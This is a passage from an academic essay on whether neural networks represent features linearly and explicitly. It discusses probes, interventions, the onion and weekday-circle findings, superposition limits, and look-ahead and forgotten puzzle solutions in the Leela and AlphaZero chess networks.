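Let $h(x)$ be the activations at the chosen location for input $x$, and let $y(x)$ be the correct value of the feature. The network has formed a linear representation of the feature if there are weights $W$ and constants $b$ such that

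$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\,\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error of a reading, $\varepsilon$ is the error we will tolerate, and the left side is the average error over the inputs. If we count each wrong answer as 1, the Othello probes for "mine" and "yours" have an average error of 0.01, and the probes for colour have average errors between 0.25 and 0.38. Ownership and colour therefore both count as linearly represented if the tolerance is 0.4, but only ownership does if it is 0.05.

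To test whether the network uses a representation, the researcher must also specify an intervention on the activations. The network uses the representation if the intervention changes its output as a change in the feature should. In the Othello network, for example, changing the encoded state of a disc from "yours" to "mine" should change which moves the network treats as legal.

The definition of formation allows only linear readings, which keeps it from being trivial, as it would be if any map were allowed. The way a neuron reads its inputs partly justifies this restriction. The definition still covers more than single numbers, because $y(x)$ can be a list. For example, a network that places the days of the week on a circle can satisfy it if we take the feature to be the two coordinates of a point on the circle. But the researcher chooses $W$ and $b$, and the network need not contain anything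 like them. With a tolerance of 0.3, even Hewitt and Liang's random tags would count as linearly represented in ELMo. A claim about what a network computes with must therefore also meet the requirement of use.

Specifying the feature, the location and the data matters in practice. Lee and colleagues cite work on two language models that linearly represented the relation between a country and its capital, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. Linear representations tended to appear for pairs that often occurred together in the training data. The layer also mattered in one 28-layer model, where probing and steering for properties such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at the 15th layer.

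On this definition, the claim "the network represents forks" is too vague to test. Testing it requires specifying a chess network, a layer, a set of positions, how often a linear reading may be wrong about whether a move creates a fork, and how changing that reading should affect the probability of the move. The claim could be true for positions from master games and false for composed puzzles.

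## Whether linear representation requires explicit computation

Suppose a chess network passed such a test for forks, and for every other feature that anyone thought to try. It would then represent a great deal explicitly. It still wouldn't follow that the network ranks moves by a rule that it contains in numerical form, which is roughly what Smith meant by "secretly" explicit. To reach that conclusion we would need an argument like this one:

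1. The network ranks moves as some rule of good play requires.
2. If a network acts as a rule requires, it uses a feature that stands for the rule.
3. Every feature that a network uses is a direction.
4. A direction that later parts of the network read as standing for something is an explicit representation of that thing.
5. So the network represents the rule explicitly.

The linear representation hypothesis supplies only step 3, and the weak version doesn't supply that, because it covers only some features. The weak version would be true of a network that had one direction for each piece on each square and did everything after that in some other way.

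The strong linear representation hypothesis applies to every feature the network uses. No feature represents tacit content, so such content isn't an exception. In machine 3, for example, every quantity is represented as a direction, but the rule for subtracting the value of an endangered piece exists only as a weight.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is close to Fodor's principle that nothing we know or want can cause behaviour unless we represent it explicitly. One can accept the strong hypothesis and reject that principle. Step 2 is more plausible for reasons than for rules, since several later steps in the computation may need the information that a move creates a fork. But this argument about reuse doesn't depend on the format being linear.

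If we counted as a feature anything that affects what the network does, step 2 would be true by definition but step 3 would be false, so the inference would still fail. Machine 4's scores, for example, depend on a queen being worth 9, but no activation in it stands for that value.

### What a neuron reads is always a direction

The hypothesis can also look better supported than it is, because in some places the network's architecture guarantees that it holds. An ordinary neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$, so its response depends on its inputs only through the single number $w \cdot x$, and it can only detect things in one step along the direction $w$. This is true for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training.

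Some language models use a different kind of neuron. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, describe the one in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. It computes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. This gated neuron also reads only directions, but it reads two of them and multiplies the results, so it can do more in one step. Take the same-sign format described earlier, which no ordinary neuron can read in one step. A gated neuron can, if $g$ and $u$ are both (1, 1). It gives about 3.5 for (1, 1), about 0.5 for (−1, −1), and exactly 0 for both mixed cases. The argument that a network needs an extra layer to decode a non-linear format is therefore weaker for networks with gated neurons.

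The same goes for a network's choice of move. If $h$ is the last hidden layer, the scores of moves A and B are $s_A = w_A \cdot h + b_A$ and $s_B = w_B \cdot h + b_B$, and

$$s_A - s_B = (w_A - w_B) \cdot h + (b_A - b_B).$$

So the direction $w_A - w_B$ in the last hidden layer encodes how much higher the network scores move A than move B. A network that scores 1,000 possible moves has 499,500 such directions, one for each pair. A linear probe for the difference in scores would be perfectly accurate, and adding a positive multiple of $w_A - w_B$ to the activations would raise A's score relative to B's. Both the probe and the intervention would also work in an untrained network that plays at random.

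Lee and colleagues make a similar point about language models. Some often-cited theoretical work addresses why concepts such as gender have linear representations. It defines the model by its last step, which multiplies the final activations by a list of numbers for each word to determine the next word. The results therefore apply to the last layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against using them to justify claims about earlier layers.

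Every network therefore explicitly represents its own weighted sums and its final choice. A proponent has to claim more than this to say something that could be false, for instance that a few directions account for the activations on any one input, that many later parts of the network read the same directions, and that we can say what the directions stand for without listing the weights. The architecture guarantees none of this. If the next layer has 4,000 neurons, it reads up to 4,000 directions, and each could be a different arbitrary mix of board facts that only one neuron uses.

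*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that the activations for every input are a sum of at most $K$ directions, or features, from some list, and that every combination of features occurs. Suppose a second, different list describes the same activations exactly and is efficient, meaning that any shorter list needs more features per input, and any list that needs fewer features per input is longer. The paper proves that for some inputs the second list must use at least $2K$ features. For example, if the original list needs up to 20 features per input, the second sometimes needs at least 40. So under these assumptions we can't swap one list for another that is just as good, and a claim that a particular list is the right one can be wrong. Even the right list would describe only the activations, and we would still have to find out which of its directions later layers use.

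### A later layer can undo a non-linear code

If non-linear codes stopped networks from doing their jobs, the strong hypothesis would be true of any network that works. They don't. Suppose one part of a network outputs a list of activations $h$, and the rest computes $g(h)$ from it. Choose any reversible function $\varphi$. Add layers that replace $h$ with $\varphi(h)$, followed by layers that apply the reverse function. For every input the output is

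$$g\big(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(h))\big) = g(h),$$

just as before. But between the added layers the activations are $\varphi(h)$, and a feature that was a direction in $h$ need not be one there. Sutter and colleagues put reversible functions into the researcher's decoder, where they could make a network appear to compute things it didn't. Here the network itself does the decoding, so it really does use the non-linear code.

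For a small example, let $p$ be 1 if the queen is under attack and 0 if not, and let $q$ be 1 if the king is in check and 0 if not. A network could store both in the single activation $z = p + 2q$, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Later neurons can recover them with

$$q = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2), \qquad p = z - 2q.$$

One neuron can detect whether the king is in check by testing whether $z$ is above 1.5, but detecting whether the queen is under attack takes more than a single ordinary neuron, because the queen is under attack when $z$ is 1 or 3 and safe when $z$ is 0 or 2. The network first has to compute $q$ and subtract its contribution from $z$.

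Features stored this way quickly become harder to read as their number grows. Ten features stored with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 give a number between 0 and 1,023. To read the feature with weight 1 in a single layer, the network needs a function that switches between 0 and 1 a total of 1,023 times. Each ReLU neuron adds one bend to the function, so this takes at least 1,022 neurons. The network could instead remove the features one at a time, starting with the largest, but that takes many layers. Noise is also a problem, because an error of half a unit in a number as large as 1,023 is enough to make the smallest feature's value ambiguous. If each feature had its own direction, one neuron could read any of them.

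The argument about reuse applies here too. If several parts of a network use these features, decoding them once and writing the results along separate directions takes less computation than decoding them in each part, and it makes them linear again. This is a good reason to expect linear codes in many places. The argument is weaker where few parts of the network use the information, where dimensions are scarce, or where the network uses the features one after another anyway.

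### Linear or not, used or not

Whether a representation is linear and whether the network uses it are separate questions. Researchers have found cases of all four combinations.

| | The network uses it | No sign that the network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Time of day, along a direction of its own; relations that are common in training text, such as country and capital | The random word tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task |
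| Not a single direction, or not linear at all | Days of the week on a circle; symbols that small recurrent networks store by magnitude | Time of day as a position between two days on the weekday circle |

The clearest non-linear case comes from a task in which a network needs its features one after another. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on such a task in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time, updating a list of activations called the hidden state. Each network read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. When it started repeating them, all its information about the sequence was in the hidden state.

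Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions in the hidden state. To test this, they changed the part that supposedly held one position and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They also tested whether the networks stored pairs of neighbouring symbols in this way. Neither hypothesis held for the smallest networks, even though these could do the task.

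| Numbers in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intervention: directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Intervention: directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Intervention: magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

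The small networks use magnitude instead. A symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, but the network adds each new symbol at a smaller scale than the last. When the network starts repeating the sequence, the first symbol dominates the hidden state, so the network outputs it and subtracts it, which leaves the second symbol dominant. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network peels them layer by layer. By their count, a network with a separate direction for every symbol in every position would have to distinguish about 300 directions, while an onion representation needs only 30. Probes designed to read the whole sequence at once from the 64-number state failed, including a non-linear one, but probes that removed the symbols in turn succeeded.

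The magnitude intervention also worked on the large networks, which have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues think it worked because the large networks also store the symbols in order, so the trained intervention could imitate what these networks do. An intervention can therefore succeed even when it doesn't match the network's format.

This result refutes the claim that all networks store everything they use along separately readable directions. The networks' knowledge of the sequence still isn't tacit, because the hidden state stands for the symbols and later steps use it that way. The first symbol is explicit from the start, and each of the others becomes easy to read once the network has removed the ones before it. So a representation doesn't have to be linear to be explicit, and a network may not use every linear representation it contains.

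Defenders can answer that the networks were tiny, the task was artificial, and the larger networks found linear solutions. Csordás and colleagues accept that they tested only one kind of recurrent network, and that an onion representation suits only sequences recalled in a fixed order. But they point out that large language models also have to fit an enormous number of features into relatively few dimensions, so a similar pressure might exist there, though they didn't test this.

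### Days on a circle

The best-known challenge from language models is the weekday circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took the directions that sparse autoencoders had found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped those that pointed in similar ways, and looked at the activations each group could reconstruct. In one group the seven days of the week lay in order around a circle, and in another the twelve months did.

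They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. For each problem, the researchers moved the model's position on the circle to that of a different day or month and set the rest of the activations at that word to their average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 weekday and 10 month problems.

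We can number the days from 0 to 6, starting with Sunday, and place day $k$ at the point $(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7}, \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7})$. The first coordinate alone doesn't identify the day, since Monday and Saturday share the same value. But a neuron in the next layer can pick out Tuesday in one step by using both coordinates. If its weights are Tuesday's coordinates, the weighted sum is 1 for Tuesday, about 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days. Adding a bias of −0.8 makes the result positive only for Tuesday.

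Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis usually reply that a feature may have several dimensions, and Engels and colleagues largely agree. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After the title caused discussion, they explained that the circles are linear because they lie in a flat plane, and non-linear only because a plane has more than one dimension. They proposed a revised hypothesis in which activations are a sum of many features, each with a small number of dimensions.

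If a feature can have any number of dimensions, as this reply allows, we could call all the activations in a layer one feature, and the hypothesis could never fail. To prevent this, Engels and colleagues require a feature to be irreducible. Roughly, this means that no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, such as a place's latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog. They concede that this definition is purely statistical, with no reference to what the model does with the feature, and that real features satisfy it only to a degree.

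The extra dimension hardly affects whether the representation is explicit, because two numbers that later layers read together as "Tuesday" represent the day just as explicitly as one number would. The circle is a bigger problem for the strong feature hypothesis, according to which each direction has its own meaning.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds two days to Monday by turning the day into a number, adding in the ordinary way, and converting the sum back into a day, rather than by moving two steps around the circle. At layer 18, the model combines the day with the number of days to add, but the circle for the answer can't be found reliably at that point in the sentence until layers 22 to 25. The interventions by Engels and colleagues show that models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they calculate with its shape.

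### Positions that mean nothing to the model

Engels and colleagues also noticed that phrases such as "very early" shifted a day towards the previous day on the circle, and "very late" shifted it towards the next. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea on three models in *Spokes, not a Ring* and reported their main results for Llama-3.1-8B.

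The sentences given to the model combined 22 clock times with the seven days. Early and late times shifted the days around the circle as Engels and colleagues had found, but never by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the circle.

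The researchers then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and recorded which hour the model predicted. Moving Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of equal size along a direction outside the plane, which they found by comparing late times with early ones, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model uses a direction for time of day, but someone who looked only at the circle would have found a systematic pattern and probably misread it.

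Other tests suggested that the points on the circle between the days don't represent anything. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. For sentences that were ambiguous between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in line with one of the two days rather than falling halfway round from one to the other. They did move towards the centre of the circle, to a radius 21–27% smaller when the sentence was evenly balanced. Gupta and colleagues think the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They caution that days are discrete anyway, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

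### Relations that are linear when they are common

The link between linear relations and training frequency, mentioned earlier, comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied factual relations such as the one between a musician and his instrument. Let $s$ be the activations for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let $o$ be the final activations from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many non-linear layers lie between the two. But for some relations one fixed set of weights and constants gives a good approximation for nearly every pair:

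$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation. They then used the estimates to edit $s$ so that the model would give another answer from the same relation, such as "guitar". They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if this worked more than 90% of the time. They also counted how often about 10,000 names and other terms occurred together in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models, and repeated the measurements at eight stages of training.

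The linear approximation worked better for relations whose two sides had occurred together more often in the training data (a correlation of 0.82). Relations became reliably linear once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether the model reached that number early or late in training made no difference. Some relations below the threshold were also linear.

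This is evidence against the idea that a network's architecture automatically produces a linear format. It doesn't show that models handle rare relations non-linearly, though, because linearity also correlated with accuracy. Where no linear approximation worked, the model may often not have known the answers. The researchers also didn't train models on altered data, which would test whether frequency itself causes linearity.

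"Linear" also means something different here. $W$ summarises what the model's layers do to the activations for a musician as the model produces an answer. It isn't itself an activation, and no part of the model takes it as input. The musician and the instrument may both be explicit, but the relation that connects them is in the weights, so even a perfectly linear relation can be tacit.

### How many features a layer can hold

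In the usual picture, a network writes features as directions and reads them with weighted sums. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two and prove that linear reading is much harder to achieve. The code $z = p + 2q$ has linear writing without linear reading, since an attack on the queen ($p$) always adds 1 and a check ($q$) always adds 2, but no weighted sum recovers both. The onion is roughly another example, because the hidden state is approximately a sum of symbols at different scales.

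Suppose a layer has to store $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are present at once. If later layers may use any method to read them, it is enough for the number of neurons $d$ to grow in proportion to

$$k \log\frac{m}{k}.$$

This is a classical result from signal processing. If later layers have to read every feature with a weighted sum, Garg and colleagues show that the number needed lies, apart from constant factors, between

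$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k^2 \log m.$$

The square comes from interference between overlapping directions. Keeping each overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ is enough to keep the total error from $k$ features below a limit $\varepsilon$. Directions with overlaps that small exist, but the number of dimensions they need grows with the square of $k$.

The total number of features matters much less than the number present at once. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles $k^2 \log m$, which supports the idea that superposition can store many features. But if ten times as many features are present at once, linear reading takes about a hundred times as many neurons, while unrestricted reading takes only about ten times as many. Adding an ordinary neuron's constant and nonlinearity doesn't help much, because nearly the same limit applies even when the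 only task is to detect whether each feature is present.

Garg and colleagues also show that a network may write a feature along one direction and read it along another. Suppose it writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which overlap heavily. A neuron with weights (1, −1) reads only "cat", and one with weights (0, 1) reads only "happy". To read one feature alone, a neuron needs weights orthogonal to the directions in which the network writes the others. A probe for "cat" and an intervention that adds "cat" could therefore both work while using different directions.

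These limits are for the worst case, in which a layer must get every combination of $k$ features right. A real network might need fewer neurons if occasional mistakes are acceptable or if certain features rarely occur together. Still, because of these limits, a network with many features present at once and little room to store them could benefit from keeping some in a form that takes more than one step to read.

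## What chess networks represent when they choose a move

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a tree search. Its policy network is strong even without the search. Jenner and colleagues report that it has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess website Lichess when it processes each position only once.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how such a network learns. Leela plays games against itself, choosing each move by search, and records how often the search visited each available move. Training then adjusts the policy network so that its probabilities match these counts. In the earlier example with 100 simulations, the search visited move A 70 times and move B 30 times, so the targets would be 0.7 and 0.3. If the network gives the two moves probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, training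 tries to reduce

$$-0.7\ln p_A - 0.3\ln p_B,$$

which is smallest when $p_A$ is 0.7 and $p_B$ is 0.3.

The network learns to produce the result of a search directly from the board. The search tree in that example also contained the strong reply that refuted B, but the training target leaves it out. A network could match the target by finding the refutation, by recognising a type of position in which moves like B tend to fail, or in some other way. Training on visit counts doesn't determine which reasons, if any, the network will represent explicitly.

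The state of the board is explicit because the network receives it as input. Leela's developers encode each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, the same format the Othello network learned. For each square, they also supply a list of the squares that at least one type of piece could reach from it in one move. Part of the rules of movement is therefore explicit in the input too, although the list doesn't distinguish a knight's moves from a queen's.

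### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers first looked for reasons that human players would recognise. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) defined each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position. They took many of the formulas from Stockfish 8, an older engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation of positions by hand, and added 116 of their own. The concepts included whether the player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move.

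For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000. They did this for all 20 blocks of layers in the network and for versions saved at different points in training. This let them compare each probe with two baselines, a probe that read only the input and a probe that read a network with random weights.

For many concepts, both baselines performed poorly, and so did the probes until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, probe accuracy rose quickly from block to block and usually levelled off by the tenth. So training had made these concepts easy to read from the network, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

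McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. The match with human concepts also weakened in places as AlphaZero improved. During training, Stockfish's score for threats first became easier to read from the network and then harder, and after 100,000 steps its score for material became harder to read from the later layers. The stronger network may have used related quantities that differ from Stockfish's.

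A probe for Stockfish's total score made some of its largest errors in 12 positions where its estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's score did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's formula evaluates the board as it stands, whereas the network's activations may already have reflected the loss of the queen. If so, the network represented something like the material at risk in our four machines. We would still need an intervention to show that the network used this quantity to choose a move.

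Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't have. A 2023 preprint of this work, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, describes the method. The team used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, then looked for directions that involved only a few of its activations. They kept a direction only if they could teach the concept to another AI system and a comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games suggested that it was new. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions for these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

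This result bears on the claim that each direction has a meaning a person can understand. These directions wouldn't fit the claim if we counted only concepts people already had, but grandmasters could apparently learn them. However, the grandmasters also saw parts of AlphaZero's search, so they may have learned from lines of play that the directions themselves don't contain. Because the method was limited to linear, sparse concepts, the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge has that form.

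### A move two turns ahead

A future move is a better candidate for an explicit reason. In one of Jenner and colleagues' example puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 (the first move), Black has to take it with a pawn (the second), and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4 (the third). The third move is the reason for the first, since without the checkmate White would simply have lost a knight.

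They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which only one first move wins. To find positions where simple heuristics were unlikely to be enough, they discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve. Of the rest, they kept only the roughly 22,500 that the main network solved.

Leela's policy network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so it has a separate list of activations for each square at each layer. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which lists affected its choice of move. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered board, for example by removing a piece, that changed the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran the main network on the original board, replaced the activations on one square at one layer with those from the altered board, and let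 the network finish its computation.

They measured the effect as the change in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that move. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the destination of the first move mattered most in the late layers. But in the middle layers, the destination of the third move became important. At layer 10, patching this square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

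Information on h4 must reach g6 before it can influence the knight's move. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information between tokens. For every pair of tokens, a head computes a number that determines how much information passes from one to the other. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so each of its 360 heads computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 such numbers for a position.

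L12H12, a head in layer 12, often passes information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. When Jenner and colleagues set the number for this pair of squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together.

They also trained a probe to identify the third move's destination. If $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$ and $h_1$ is the list on the first move's destination, the probe gives each square the score

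$$(U h_y)\cdot(V h_1) + c,$$

where training sets $U$, $V$ and $c$, and it picks the square with the highest score. After layer 12 it was right 92% of the time. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time.

This probe multiplies activations from two squares, so it isn't linear. But an attention head scores pairs of squares in nearly the same way, so the next layer could do nearly everything the probe does. The future move therefore meets the requirement that the network can extract it with little computation.

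The interventions show that the network uses information on that square, but patching replaces all the information there. A more specific test would change only the encoded third move, say from a rook move to a bishop move, and check whether the preference for the first move changed accordingly. Even without that test, the probe and the interventions together are good evidence that the network explicitly represents the third move in many of these puzzles. The network learned from visit counts that don't include a third move. It presumably came to represent one because doing so helps it predict where a search will spend its time.

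The case is much weaker for the rules of how pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do this for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook to h4, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from h4, except back to the square the rook came from. This tested whether the network used these heads to work out what the rook would do there. In puzzles with more than three moves, this kind of intervention reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

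The rook heads seem to apply the rule for how rooks move, and these experiments give no evidence that another part of the network reads a statement of that rule. We also can't assume that the rule has a single common cause, because the 29 heads are spread throughout the network and might serve different purposes.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for later moves in the same network. The fifth move mattered in most types of puzzle. The seventh, which is the player's fourth move, had a small but measurable effect in patching experiments, and a probe could read it from the network only slightly better than from a random one. Cruz thinks seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

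He also found that the network uses more than one mechanism to look ahead. L12H12 matters most in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. In puzzles where all three moves go to different squares, no single head has much effect. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't.

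By the common-cause test, no single factor underlies all of the network's look-ahead, but some factors cover many cases. L12H12, for example, responds to the same pattern even when it occurs on the third, fourth and fifth moves of a line, or on the fifth, sixth and seventh.

The role of the opponent's moves is harder to judge. Probes can read the second and fourth moves from the activations, but patching the activations at those moves' destination squares has little direct effect. The information might contribute indirectly, or it might be available without being useful.

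Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz wanted to know whether the network also compares alternatives, as a search does. He looked for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 0.3 and was confident about how play would continue after either. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all his conditions.

Suppose moves A and B lead to different lines. If the network favors B partly because of the third move in B's line, then disrupting the activations on that move's square should make A more likely. This often happened, and so did the reverse. The effects were fairly small, and each reported pattern includes only 36 to 111 puzzles, but the results suggest that reasons for two competing moves can be explicit at once.

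Cruz says he can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. In either case, if a state stands for "rook to h4" and later layers use it that way, the state is explicit. The distinction matters more for the procedure that produced the state, which could be tacit whether the network tried out moves or recognised a familiar pattern.

### A ranking from every layer

An explicit reason doesn't always determine which move the network chooses. Sandmann and colleagues showed this by reading a ranking of moves from every layer. Their method extends a technique called the logit lens. It runs the network up to a given layer, sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, and passes the result to the part of the network that normally turns the final activations into move probabilities. It doesn't train a probe, so the ranking can't come from anything a probe has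 learned.

To find out how good these rankings were, Sandmann and colleagues let them play against one another, always choosing the top move.

| Ranking read from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before the first layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

The full network's Elo rating is 598 points higher than layer 13's, so it should score about 97% against layer 13. Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, then slowly until about layer 10, and then quickly again.

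The early rankings aren't fainter versions of the final one. Sandmann and colleagues compared them using Kendall's $\tau$, which considers every pair of moves:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

If the final ranking is B, C, A and an earlier one is C, B, A, they order two pairs of moves the same way and one pair differently, so $\tau$ is 1/3. In 10,000 positions from computer games, $\tau$ between each layer's ranking and the final one was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, where it rose sharply. The rankings were about as decisive in the middle of the network as at the end, so the later layers mostly reorder the moves instead of strengthening an existing preference.

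In one puzzle, for instance, the ranking at the input favoured queen moves, and early layers favoured captures. A winning knight sacrifice ranked first at layer 6, fell below a queen check at layers 9 and 10, and ranked first again in the final output.

These rankings may not be choices. The part of the network that produces move probabilities normally takes only the final layer's output as input, so no part of the network uses the ranking that the researchers read from layer 6. A middle layer could also contain information about the final choice in a format that this part can't use. The results do show that the choice isn't explicit, in the form the output uses, until the last few layers.

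### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when the network ranks the correct first move highest at some earlier layer but not in its final output. To select these puzzles, they applied nearly the same conditions as Jenner and colleagues, but also required the network to give the player's later moves in the solution more than 50% probability once the preceding moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and that met the usual conditions.

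The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3% of them, the network preferred a quiet move, which neither captures a piece nor gives check. In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by giving up the queen on b1. This move had a probability of 57% at layer 13, but the final layer reduced it to 36.0%, just below the 36.1% for a quiet pawn move.

A layer can rank the right move first without having solved the puzzle. The same queen move had a probability of 63% at layer 0, where the network has barely begun to process the position. Early layers favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures. Some of these puzzles may therefore look solved in the middle of the network only because the right move is a capture.

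Sandmann and colleagues tested for this by repeating the look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, but the effects were somewhat smaller. The probe for the third move was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. By their measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching.

They also tested whether the solution depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles with look-ahead present, the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. When they blocked head L12H12's route from the third move to the first, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they blocked all of that head's other routes. Also blocking the corresponding route in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. Information can travel by other routes too, so these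 figures are lower bounds on how often the solution depended on look-ahead. The results show that in a good share of forgotten puzzles, the network had an explicit reason for the right move and still chose another.

The policy network learns to imitate a search, not to solve puzzles, so the researchers ran the search used in training on each forgotten puzzle to see whether it found the correct move. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on that move, while the policy network's median probability for it was only 15.9%. On these positions, the network had failed to reproduce the search's result without searching. In 77.5% of them, the ranking of moves at layer 13 was closer to the training target than the final ranking was.

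But on the solved puzzles, layer 13 was closer only 7.3% of the time, so the last layer usually helps. That last layer seems to apply a preference that works in most positions but fails in unusual ones. When Leela can search, it often corrects these mistakes. It found the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles with a budget of eight positions, and in 99.1% with a budget of 2,048.

### Is safety a variable?

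Sandmann and colleagues attribute the lost solutions to a learned preference for safe play. They measured preferences with Stockfish 8's handwritten formulas. Let $\Delta c_m$ be the change in a concept's score if the player makes move $m$, and let $\pi_\ell(m)$ be the probability that the ranking from layer $\ell$ gives to that move. The layer's preference for the concept is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

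Suppose a sacrifice lowers the score for the safety of the player's king by 40, and a quiet move raises it by 20. If a middle layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.7 and the quiet move 0.3, its preference is the average change in score weighted by those probabilities, 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20 = −22. If the final layer reverses the probabilities, its preference is 2. Similarly, the researchers found that over 10,000 positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

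This measure summarises which moves a layer favours. It uses only move probabilities and Stockfish's formula, so it would give the same result whether or not anything in the network represented safety. Similarly, the remark that the chess program wanted its queen out early could be true whether or not anything in the program represented that goal.

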